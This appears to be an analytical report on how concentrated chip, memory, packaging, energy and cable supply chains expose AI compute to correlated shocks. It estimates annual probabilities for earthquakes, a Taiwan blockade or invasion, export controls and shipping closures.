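# Correlated supply shocks to AI compute and what they imply for development timelines

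## Where AI compute comes from and where its supply is concentrated

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. These chips come from one of the most concentrated industries in the world. One contract manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all of the processors, and three companies make the fast memory that sits beside them. The processor and memory factories depend on imported fuel, rare gases and refined metals, and many of them are within a few hours' flight of one another in East Asia.

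This geography matters for forecasting AI progress because an earthquake, a blockade or a fuel shortage in the wrong place could stop several stages of production in the same week. A supply shock is a sudden fall in the supply of chips, or of anything needed to make, power or connect them. Shocks are correlated when they occur together more often than independent events would. Forecasters need to know how likely such disruptions are, how much forecasts of compute change when they allow a failure in one part of the supply chain to spread to others, and whether a shock makes developers and governments race harder and cut corners for fear of losing to a rival, or slows them all down. The answers depend on what an AI chip needs and who supplies it.

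### One chip, from silicon to data centre

NVIDIA's B300, one of the main AI processors of 2025, begins as a disc of very pure silicon, probably from one of the Japanese firms that lead that trade. TSMC builds the processor's circuits on the disc layer by layer, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The finished disc is an advanced logic wafer, meaning one made with a manufacturing generation that the industry labels 5 nm or below, and it yields a few dozen processor dies. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

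Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, and it will stay there for years. TSMC's first Arizona plant already makes 4 nm chips, and a second should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. But *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company plans thirteen new plants for advanced wafers and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

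The B300 also carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertically stacked memory dies and passes data to the processor far faster than ordinary memory can. SK hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea. The third maker, Micron, is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so it reduces geographic risk less than its nationality suggests. CNAS counts more than twenty significant memory producers in the 1990s, most of which failed in the industry's repeated price crashes.

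Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC does nearly all of this work too. The package then goes onto a substrate, a small, very dense circuit board. More firms can make substrates, but they are also short of capacity. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced agreements with Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea to expand it.

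Next, a contract manufacturer mounts the chip in a server, along with ordinary processors and memory and many small electrical parts. An AI server uses three to ten times as many capacitors as a traditional one, according to an analyst quoted in *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026). Chen found that in mid-2026 the shortage was spreading to power chips, copper-clad laminates, glass fabric and the industrial gases that chipmaking tools use. Murata, the Japanese market leader in ceramic capacitors, planned to raise some prices by 10 to 40 per cent from July. Each of these parts is cheap compared with the processor, but the server can't be completed if one is missing.

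Frontier training joins thousands of these servers into a single machine using switches, network cards and optical links. The switch chips are also logic dies, and CNAS notes that logic wafers go into networking chips, central processors and parts of memory chips. A long stoppage at TSMC would therefore cut off the supply of AI processors, switches and some memory components together, so a forecaster who treats these as three separate risks will get the odds wrong.

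The last requirement is electricity. Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of world consumption, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The world total is of little use to a forecaster because the limits are local. A country can have ample generation while one district lacks the substations and lines to deliver it. In Ireland, data centres' share of national electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and the regulator now requires new ones to provide their own generation or storage.

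| Stage | Main suppliers and places | Minerals and helium | Gas-fired electricity | Undersea cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | TSMC (Taiwan, some in Arizona); raw wafers from Japan; lithography machines from the Netherlands | Quartz, tungsten, cobalt, copper; helium to cool wafers during processing | Heavy, round-the-clock load on Taiwan's grid | Design files and orders from customers abroad |
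| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (plants in Taiwan, Japan and the US) | Much the same metals; helium | Heavy load, mostly on South Korea's grid | Orders and engineering data |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan); substrates from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | Copper, tin, glass fabric; little helium | Moderate load on Taiwan's grid | Orders and engineering data |
| Server | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwanese firms with plants in Asia and North America) | Copper, aluminium, tantalum; helium inside large hard disks | Light | Little |
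| Network | NVIDIA and Broadcom (US designers, dies from TSMC); optical modules from China and the US | Germanium for fibre, gallium and indium for lasers; helium in fibre-making | Light | Traffic between continents |
| Power | Local utilities; gas turbines from the US, Germany and Japan | Copper and electrical steel | In the US, gas generates more electricity than any other source | None |

Several stages of the AI compute supply chain depend on the same few inputs. In 2024, gas plants generated more than two-fifths of Taiwan's electricity and more than a quarter of South Korea's, and both countries import nearly all of that gas by sea. Qatar, a large exporter of liquefied gas, also produced about a third of the world's helium, so the 2026 Gulf crisis could disrupt gas, helium and shipping together. China refines most of the world's tungsten, gallium and germanium.

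Some supply disruptions affect chip production faster than others. A fab loses production as soon as it loses stable power. Shortages of helium and metals take longer to have an effect because factories and their suppliers hold stocks. A cable break would slow communication with customers and cut distant users off from data centres that were still running, but a wafer line that already had its designs could continue.

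### How much of each component AI chips use

Supplier concentration matters, but so does who else buys the same components, because a chip designer that loses supply may be able to get some that would have gone to another buyer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 per cent of its HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic output.

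The institute took each designer's chip sales volumes from financial filings and analysts' reports, and used each chip's specifications to convert them into wafers, packaging and memory. It then divided these amounts by estimated world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and about $31.6 billion of HBM.

AI chips used 12 per cent of the logic supply, or roughly 400,000 wafers. The rest went into phones, personal computers and other products, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding Apple or a phone-chip designer. They could not do the same for HBM and CoWoS, because AI chips already used almost all of the supply. On the 2025 figures, a shock that halved the output of both logic and memory factories would reduce the memory available for AI chips by about half, but perhaps not reduce their logic supply at all.

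Some of these figures are uncertain because Epoch AI had to infer packaging capacity and yields, which neither TSMC nor the chip designers publish. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11 per cent for logic, and 80 to 85 per cent for CoWoS after TSMC had expanded. The remainder reflects estimation error and designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Huawei and Microsoft, rather than idle capacity. The simulation behind the ranges draws each uncertain quantity independently, so if the errors share a source, the true uncertainty is wider than the published one. These uncertainties are much too small to close the gap between 12 per cent for logic and 80 or 90 per cent for CoWoS.

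According to the same work, logic dies leave fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. HBM must be on hand when packaging begins, so makers also use it at least 8 weeks ahead. A factory stoppage therefore affects AI developers two to four months later, depending on the stage it hits.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

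The tightest stage in the supply chain has changed more than once. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC responded by expanding CoWoS capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the limit. Through 2024 Chinese companies bought a good deal of it, until new US export controls shut them out. Meanwhile, American designers moved to chips that carry far more HBM, such as NVIDIA's B300, which has about twice as much as the earlier H200. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly the whole HBM supply. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025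 HBM made up around two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components.

Memory makers could not expand as quickly as TSMC. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, so making more HBM leaves fewer wafers for other memory. CNAS adds that the makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and that new clean rooms take years to build. SK hynix's planned plants probably won't ease the shortage before late 2027, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

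By late 2026 the shortage had spread to nearly all working memory (DRAM). World DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter, 369 per cent more than a year before, while the volume shipped rose only about 4 per cent, according to market research reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because prices of ordinary memory rose faster. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, run partly on general-purpose servers that contain large amounts of ordinary DRAM. Shipments of phones and personal computers dropped by about a fifth.

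In October 2025 SK hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025). A year later it expected a general memory shortage through 2030, three years beyond its earlier forecast, as Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. SK hynix earned an 80 per cent operating margin that quarter and has a strong incentive to overstate scarcity. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* is more cautious, citing industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027 and possibly beyond.

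Signed contracts are better evidence of the memory shortage than forecasts are. Fourteen large cloud companies have signed long-term agreements that cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Across the industry, memory makers have committed up to 70 per cent of their capacity in deals of three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). SK hynix told investors that, counting orders still under negotiation, it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the call, also reports that some buyers are moving from stacks of twelve memory dies to stacks of eight so that they can equip more processors with the same amount of memory.

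*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. A fall that large in total production would be surprising, given that SK hynix plans to bring a new plant to full capacity by the end of the year. The makers are more likely holding back shipments to buyers without long-term contracts, though this is a guess. If so, developers could buy much less memory quickly after a shock than total output suggests.

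Logic chip production has lost much of the slack it had in 2025. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity early that year and at or above 100 per cent from its last months, partly because the company put off maintenance. Newer AI chips are moving onto those lines. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other processors, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Accounts of the October earnings call differ on the outlook. 郑 reported that the chairman could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow, while 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reported that the company expects 2027 to be tighter than 2026. Either way, a forecaster who carries the 12 per cent figure forward to 2027 will overstate how many wafers AI companies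 could still win from other buyers.

Power is still a constraint. CNAS describes it as the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, before chips took its place, and the main limit still varies by company. The two limits also interact, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

### Stocks, buffers and cascades

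The *stock* of AI compute is the capacity already installed in the world's data centres, and the *flow* is what suppliers deliver in a given period. The $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that NVIDIA reported for the quarter ending in October 2026 measures a flow. A factory shutdown cuts the flow but not the stock. Developers can keep training models on the chips they have, and old chips become more valuable. CNAS cites data showing that an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2023, costs more to rent than it did several years ago.

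A *buffer* is a stock of goods, or spare capacity, that keeps production going after a supply stops. Chinese companies built one in late 2024 by stockpiling HBM ahead of the American export controls. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks that December. Spare capacity has nearly vanished since then, and factories that run at full output and postpone maintenance cannot make up lost weeks of production.

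An *essential input* is one that production cannot continue without, however plentiful the other inputs are. HBM is essential to the B300 because finished processor dies cannot become working chips without it. Whether an input is essential depends on whether anyone can substitute for it in time. Its price is a poor guide to this, as the capacitors show.

Several supplies can fail together through a *common cause* or a *cascade*. In a common cause, one event hits several inputs directly. For example, a large earthquake in Taiwan could damage wafer plants and packaging plants at once. In a cascade, the damage spreads along a dependency, as when a gas shortage leads to blackouts, the blackouts stop a wafer plant, and a server factory in Mexico runs out of processors months later. One disaster can cause both kinds of failure. The distinction matters for forecasting because the chance of a common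 cause depends on geography, while the reach of a cascade depends on who supplies whom and how large the buffers are.

Public information on who supplies whom is patchy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents the industry as a graph linking each supplier to its customers, and argues that chokepoints can turn a local shock into a system-wide one. Software extracted the links from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. The search began from 36 AI model developers, so the map is densest around those companies and thinner among the makers of gases, substrates and glass fabric. It also leaves out private contracts. A cascade model based only on this graph would miss some of the links through which a shock to materials would spread.

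Suppose an event halts TSMC's wafer and packaging plants for the same four weeks, nothing on the production lines is damaged, and there is no spare capacity to catch up afterwards. Chips that have already been packaged keep shipping for about eight weeks, and then deliveries stop for four. There is no second gap, because the dies that were waiting to be packaged when the plants stopped are still there when they restart. At NVIDIA's recent rate of about $8.3 billion a week, buyers lose about $33 billion worth of equipment.

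If the two halts happen separately, with the wafer plants stopping first and the packaging plants several months later, each causes its own four-week gap and the loss doubles to about $66 billion. Simultaneous halts can therefore reduce the total damage when the stages follow one another in a single line, but they increase it where one supplier or stockpile would otherwise have covered for another. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that the lines survive intact. If a blackout spoils half-made wafers, the plant has to start them again, and the gap grows by the weeks of work lost.

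## Estimating how likely each disruption is

To use an example like that four-week halt, a forecaster has to know how often such halts happen, how long they last, and how much of the world's AI chip output they stop. For some hazards, forecasters can estimate the frequency from past events. Earthquakes ruin wafers in Taiwan several times a decade, and an undersea cable breaks somewhere in the world every few days. But China has never blockaded Taiwan's main island, so any estimate of how likely a blockade is relies on judgement.

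Published forecasts usually cover several years at once, and they need converting before they can sit beside a yearly earthquake rate. If an event has probability P of happening within T years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance in any one year is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 25 per cent chance over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of about 2.8 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to about 6.7 per cent. Dividing by ten gives 2.5 and 5 per cent, which is too low because each year's risk applies only if the event hasn't already happened.

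For hazards with a historical record, the annual rate λ is the number of events divided by the number of years, and the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). When the count is zero or one, a common correction adds half an event before dividing, since a clean record doesn't mean zero risk. These estimates assume that the future resembles the period counted, and most of the arguments below concern that assumption.

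### Earthquakes

On 6 February 2016 a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan, where TSMC has a cluster of plants around the city of Tainan. That day TSMC (2016) expected more than 95 per cent of its tools to be back to normal in two or three days. Eleven days later, after finding more damage to half-made wafers than it first thought, TSMC (2016) announced delays of 10 to 50 days at the worst-hit plant. Shipments of about 100,000 twelve-inch wafers were delayed from the first quarter to the second, along with 20,000 smaller ones from another plant. No building failed, and power, water and gas suffered no serious damage. With its quarterly results, TSMC (2016) said it expected the delayed shipments to lift the following quarter.

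The earthquake of 3 April 2024 did less harm even though it was much bigger. At magnitude 7.2, it was the largest in Taiwan for 25 years. According to TSMC (2024), more than 70 per cent of its tools recovered within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The company scrapped an undisclosed number of wafers and estimated its loss at NT$3 billion after insurance.

A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 cost TSMC more than the 7.2 had. TSMC (2025) estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion, a little over half a day's revenue at that month's rate, and again gave no wafer count. Press estimates of the number of wafers affected differ by a factor of about three. Shilov's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gave the lower figure. Taiwanese newspaper reports collected in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) put the damage at 25,000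 to 30,000 wafers in Fab 18, which makes 3 nm and 5 nm chips, and more than 30,000 in the older Fab 14. Fab 18 was fully running again two days after the earthquake, while Fab 14's recovery date was still uncertain.

Counting large-magnitude earthquakes in a national catalogue is a poor way to estimate how often fabs will be damaged, because magnitude measures the energy released at the source and damage depends on the shaking at each site. In April 2024 the Tainan site recorded an intensity of only 4. The magnitude 7.0 earthquake of 27 December 2025 shook the southern plants, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, at an intensity of 2 to 3 without affecting production. According to press reports in TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025), supply-chain sources expected TSMC to be close to full output within about two days, but a large memory plant in Taoyuan, in the north, had broken quartz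 furnace tubes and needed at least three to five days to recover.

Two older earthquakes complete the record. After the magnitude 7.5 earthquake of September 1999, TSMC did not regain full power until the fifth day. Its wafer production was at 20 per cent that day and 90 per cent on the eighth, according to Semiconductor Digest. TSMC (2010) estimated that it lost about a day and a half of wafer movement to an earthquake in March 2010.

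That makes at least six production-stopping earthquakes in a little over 27 years, or 0.22 a year, which implies a 20 per cent chance of one or more in any given year. With so few events, the 95 per cent range for that chance is wide, from about 8 to 38 per cent. TSMC has many more plants than it had in 1999, so an earthquake is more likely to hit one. But it has also hardened them, with stronger equipment anchors from 2000, dampers from 2008, and foundations at Tainan that cut the shaking by a quarter, according to TSMC's *Earthquake Continuity Plans Surpassing Legal Requirements*. Hardening seems to have shortened the stoppages more than it has reduced their number.

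Stoppages typically last two to eight days. On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which recorded an intensity of 5+ (Chen, 2026, *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*). The plant was fully back to normal a week later, within the typical range (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*). Deliveries can be delayed for much longer than the tools are down, because replacing a scrapped logic wafer takes around three months.

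The high estimate of losses at Fab 18 in January 2025 is 25,000 to 30,000 wafers. That is under 1 per cent of Epoch AI's figure of 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the whole of 2025, or about three days of world output. AI chips used an eighth of that supply, so their proportional share of the loss would be three or four thousand wafers.

The same earthquake would disrupt supply more now. In January 2025 TrendForce judged that most advanced wafers entering production were for inventory, and that the older Tainan lines were running at 70 to 80 per cent of capacity. TSMC could therefore promise to make up the lost production and keep its full-year outlook unchanged. Its advanced lines have since filled up, so it has little room to do that again.

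None of the six earthquakes did structural damage to a TSMC plant. A rupture close to Tainan would be more worrying. Taipei Times (2022) reported that Taiwan's weather bureau regards three or four faults beneath Chiayi County and Tainan as high-risk and declined to give details for fear of causing panic. No one has recorded movement on these faults for a long time, so they may have built up a lot of energy. The bureau's seismology director said that even the long-term probability of an earthquake is difficult to calculate.

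Seismologists estimate the likelihood of earthquake shaking with hazard models. For each fault, they combine an estimated rate of rupture with an equation for how shaking fades with distance to calculate the chance that shaking at a given site exceeds a given level. *Probabilistic seismic hazard assessment for Taiwan* (Gao, 2025) presents a new version of such a model, with refined data on past earthquakes and the structures that cause them. Building codes in many countries use the level of shaking that these models give a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or 0.2 per cent a year.

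There has been no month-long loss of a whole site in 27 years. Counting zero events as half an event gives a higher upper estimate of 0.5 / 27, or 1.9 per cent a year. About 1 per cent a year is a reasonable working estimate. The outage would last at least three months if every wafer in progress had to start again, or years if buildings failed.

### Blockade or invasion of Taiwan

Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of volunteer forecasters, asks whether China will engage in a "full-scale blockade" of Taiwan. In November 2025, the forecast from 90 forecasters was 40 per cent before 2030 and 70 per cent before 2035, as listed on the page for a separate Metaculus question about an invasion (casens, 2022). Both figures convert to about 12 per cent a year.

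The invasion question drew more forecasters and lower probabilities. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* had 784 forecasters and showed 25 per cent by 2030 and 34 per cent by 2035, or 4 to 6 per cent a year. By July, the figures on Metaculus were 5 per cent by 2026, 20 by 2028, 30 by 2030 and 41 by 2035, though the column's heading doesn't make clear whether these are the crowd's. They are still useful as an exercise because they don't imply a constant annual risk.

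If no invasion has happened by the start of 2026, the chance of one in 2026 or 2027 is (20 − 5) / 95, or about 16 per cent, which is 8 per cent a year. The same calculation gives 6.5 per cent a year for 2028 and 2029, and 3.4 per cent a year from 2030 to 2034. Annualising the ten-year figure alone gives 5.4 per cent a year, which understates the risk in the years that short AI timelines depend on.

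The wording of a forecasting question matters as much as the arithmetic. According to the version quoted on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, Metaculus counts an invasion once at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel have deployed to Taiwan to put the main island under Beijing's rule. That would include a landing that failed within days, but not a long stretch of inspections that slowed gas tankers. Such inspections might not count as a full-scale blockade either, though they could still leave Taiwan's plants without power. Manifold's own market, *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*, excludes blockades. It stood at 7 per cent in May 2026, equivalent to about 11 per cent a year.

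Two dozen traders set that price, and it should carry little weight. Betting against an unlikely event ties up a stake for months to earn very little, so few people bother to push the price down to its proper level. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* reports that Polymarket, where traders use real money, priced an invasion by the end of June 2026 at 2 per cent. The same problem affects that price. Forecasters who study the question closely disagree. One group, Sentinel, put the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 43 per cent, and its members' estimates ranged from 20 to 70 per cent.

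The first reason for lower estimates is the state of China's military leadership. After a series of purges, the commission that commands the armed forces has only two members left, Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, who heads its anti-corruption work. They oversee fifteen departments and five regional commands, and ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, thinks this makes an attack on Taiwan unlikely. The China analyst Amanda Hsiao went further in March 2026, arguing that the purge had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years.

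The Economist Intelligence Unit also considers an invasion unlikely and names possible American intervention as the biggest deterrent. According to the Taipei Times, the Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress describes Chinese leaders as still uncertain that their forces could take the island. Asia Society's *The Stakes* expected the status quo to last through 2026. There has been no blockade or invasion of the main island in the 77 years since 1949, so the half-event correction gives an annual probability of about 0.6 per cent.

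The same purge could also support higher estimates. ICDS raises the possibility that Xi removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a 2035 deadline to the army's 2027 target. If so, the officer most likely to oppose an early attack is gone. The same Pentagon report warns that Beijing could come to see a full amphibious invasion as the only prudent way to achieve unification.

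China's activity at sea has also grown. Since June 2026 its coast guard has kept permanent patrols in waters up to 200 nautical miles east of Taiwan, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute believes these operations erode Taiwan's awareness of threats.

These arguments don't apply equally to invasion and blockade. A severely depleted high command makes an amphibious landing much harder, but coast guard ships could enforce a blockade with far less coordination between services. The Metaculus figures also predate the purge of early 2026, and only 90 people forecast on the blockade question. A defensible estimate for the next two years is about 2 per cent a year for invasion, sharply below the crowd's figure, and 6 per cent for blockade, roughly half the crowd's. Others could reasonably choose anything from 1 to 8 per cent for invasion and from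 1 to 12 per cent for blockade. An invasion would almost certainly involve a blockade, so the two probabilities overlap and shouldn't be added.

The length of a blockade is even less certain. The American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 lasted about four weeks, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin lasted eleven months. Five months is a guess between the two. An invasion would probably stop Taiwan's output for at least two years, since a new fab takes about that long to build even in peacetime. The share at risk is the same for a blockade and an invasion, because either would cut off TSMC's and Micron's plants in Taiwan.

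### Mineral export controls

China has often used export controls on chip materials since 2023, and the record so far is reassuring for fabs. In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. Recorded shipments of both fell to zero that month and resumed in the autumn as officials granted licences. In December 2024 China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In February 2025 it began requiring export licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals, and in April it added seven rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets, lasers and coatings.

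The broadest measure came in October 2025. It covered five more rare earths and products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. It also provided for case-by-case review of exports for making logic chips of 14 nm or below. After Xi and President Trump met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the October measure until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States until 27 November 2026. The earlier licensing rules stayed in force, so Beijing restored only the possibility of a licence. A forecast for 2027 should start with whether Beijing extended those suspensions.

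China's pressure on Taiwan has been less formal. In August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, citing Nikkei Asia, described delays at Chinese customs to shipments of germanium and quartz materials. Chip-equipment makers had lost revenue and months of time. A Taiwanese executive said that Taiwan has no source outside China for quartz that meets the strict standards of chipmaking. The institute is less pessimistic, since the largest known deposits of high-purity quartz are in the United States and Taiwan bought only 0.14 per cent of American quartz exports in 2024. Fabs use quartz for furnace tubes and wafer holders, the parts that broke in the December 2025 earthquake.

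China tightened controls on chip materials six times between August 2023 and the end of 2026, counting the customs delays. That is about 1.8 times a year, so the chance of at least one new measure in a year is above 80 per cent. The chance that one stops an AI chip line is much smaller. There is no public record of a logic or HBM plant halting for lack of any of these materials, although the April 2025 controls stopped some car factories, including a Ford plant in Chicago that closed for a week.

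Chipmakers got through two earlier supply shocks by running down their stocks, paying more and finding other suppliers. Japan restricted sales of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and in 2022 the war in Ukraine shut plants that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon.

With no halts in eight shocks, the half-event correction gives 0.5 / 8, or about 6 per cent per shock. At 1.8 shocks a year, that is roughly 11 per cent a year. This estimate comes entirely from the added half event, so the true figure is probably lower, and 5 per cent a year is a reasonable guess. It can't be much lower, because the industry had spare stocks during past shocks and some of those shocks were aimed elsewhere, whereas a total cut-off directed at Taiwan would have no precedent.

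Operating chip plants need little gallium or germanium to make processors, though the metals matter more for optical links and power chips. Rare earths are used in the chipmaking tools, where yttrium coats etching chambers and strong magnets drive the stages that position wafers. A six-month export control would therefore delay new production lines before it stopped existing ones. Because memory makers can't meet demand until they finish new plants, that delay would still leave AI developers with fewer chips a year or two later.

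### Energy routes

Taiwan and South Korea import their gas by tanker, so the relevant base rate is how often ships lose the use of a major route. Since 1956, four interruptions have lasted more than a month on the main passages between Europe, the Gulf and East Asia. War closed the Suez Canal for about five months in 1956–57 and for eight years from 1967. Attacks on shipping led most large container lines to abandon the Red Sea from December 2023, and traffic through the canal fell by more than half. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 held up Qatar's gas and helium at the same time. The count excludes the grounded container ship that blocked the canal for six days in 2021. Four interruptions in 71 years is a rate of a little under 6 per cent a year.

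Only one of the four threatened East Asian fabs directly. Qatari gas for Taiwan travels east, away from Suez, so losing the canal raises costs and delays without cutting the supply. Ships carrying that gas have no way around Hormuz. During the tanker war of the 1980s, Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of ships in and around the Gulf, but the strait stayed open. One closure in 71 years, with half an event added to the count, gives an estimated rate of about 2 per cent a year.

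That is probably too low for the years just after a closure. The causes of a closure often outlast it, as at Suez, where the second closure began ten years after the first ended. A figure of 5 per cent for Hormuz is a judgement, and anything from 2 to 10 per cent would be defensible.

The Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, carries most Gulf energy bound for East Asia. Nobody has closed it since the Second World War, and ships could instead use Indonesia's Sunda or Lombok straits, which would add a few days at sea. Shipping around Taiwan has been disrupted only briefly, as in August 2022, when ships avoided Chinese live-fire zones for several days.

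A closure of the Strait of Hormuz could reduce chip output by cutting Taiwan's gas supply. Qatar supplied close to 30 per cent of Taiwan's gas in 2024, and gas generated a little over 40 per cent of the island's electricity, so about an eighth of its power depended on shipments through Hormuz. Taiwan keeps gas stocks for only around eleven days, so it would have to find replacement cargoes quickly. It would lose the full eighth only if coal plants, new cargoes and rationing elsewhere made up none of the shortfall. Even then, the drop in chip output could be quite different, because the government could choose to keep the fabs running and cut other users.

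### Undersea cables

Cable faults are the best-counted hazard. The cable industry records 150 to 200 a year worldwide, most of them accidents involving fishing gear and anchors. Repairs take from a couple of weeks to several months, depending on how soon a repair ship is free and whether the coastal state grants a permit.

In February 2024, three undersea cables failed in the Red Sea after an attack on a ship. Some of the repairs took about five months because crews had to wait for permission to work off the coast of a country at war. Several more cables broke near Jeddah in September 2025, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of slower connections through the Middle East. Taiwan's Matsu islands lost both of their cables within a week in February 2023, and their roughly 13,000 residents relied on a weak radio link for about fifty days. Taiwan's government counted three cable failures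 in each of 2023 and 2024, and five in the first two months of 2025. In June 2025, a Taiwanese court jailed a ship's captain for deliberately damaging a cable.

A single cable fault matters little because Taiwan has fourteen international cables and operators send the traffic over the others. Losing many at once is rarer. An earthquake off the southern coast in December 2006 broke nine cables, and eleven ships took 49 days to repair them. Sediment flows after Typhoon Morakot broke several more in 2009. Counting these two events since 2000 and adding half an event gives about 9 per cent a year.

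The damage falls mainly on companies that serve AI models to users. Every request to a chatbot or coding agent needs a working connection between the customer and the data centre. A longer route adds about a tenth of a second to each request. A user waiting several seconds for an answer would barely notice, but the delays add up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls to a distant server. If the surviving cables are full, requests fail.

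Training a model needs very fast links too, but they run inside one building or between sites on land. A chip plant can work with much slower links. A customer sends a design once, months before the wafers are finished, so a file that normally takes an hour to send can take a day or be carried on a disk. A month of isolation would slow repairs, because foreign toolmakers' engineers do some diagnosis remotely, but the effect on AI chip output would be close to zero.

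### Counts and judgements side by side

Multiplying each disruption's probability by the length of the outage and the share of output stopped gives a rough ranking by expected loss. In an average year, ordinary earthquakes stop about half a day of the world's advanced chip output (20 per cent of three days). A blockade, at 6 per cent a year, would stop 90 per cent of output for five months, for an expected loss of about eight days a year. An invasion, at 2 per cent, would stop the same share for two years, for an expected loss of about thirteen. The hazards frequent enough to count therefore contribute least to the expected loss. The estimate for Taiwan would change by a factor of ten if a forecaster used the Metaculus crowd's forecast instead of the historical record, so the table lists the basis for each number.

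| Hazard | Chance per year | Typical duration | AI chip output at risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake that stops fabs and scraps wafers in Taiwan | 20% (8–38%) | 2–8 days; some deliveries up to 7 weeks late | About 3 days of advanced wafers | Probability and duration: count. Wafers: press estimates |
| Earthquake that disables a whole TSMC site | About 1% (0.2–2%) | 3 months to years | Most advanced logic, if the site is Tainan | Judgement, bounded by a count of zero |
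| Blockade of Taiwan | About 6% (1–12%) | About 5 months | About 90% of advanced logic, nearly all packaging | Judgement |
| Invasion of Taiwan | About 2% (1–8%) | 2 years or more | Same as for a blockade | Judgement |
| New Chinese control on a chip material | Over 80% | Months to years | None lost so far | Count |
| Mineral control that halts an AI chip line | About 5% | Months | Small at first; later, delayed new plants | Judgement, from a count of zero |
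| Long closure of the Strait of Hormuz | About 5% (2–10%) | Weeks to months | Up to an eighth of Taiwan's electricity | Judgement; the raw count gives 2% |
| Any cable fault near Taiwan | Close to 100% | Weeks to 2 months | None | Count |
| Many cables near Taiwan lost at once | About 9% | About 7 weeks | Almost none; model serving suffers | Count of two |

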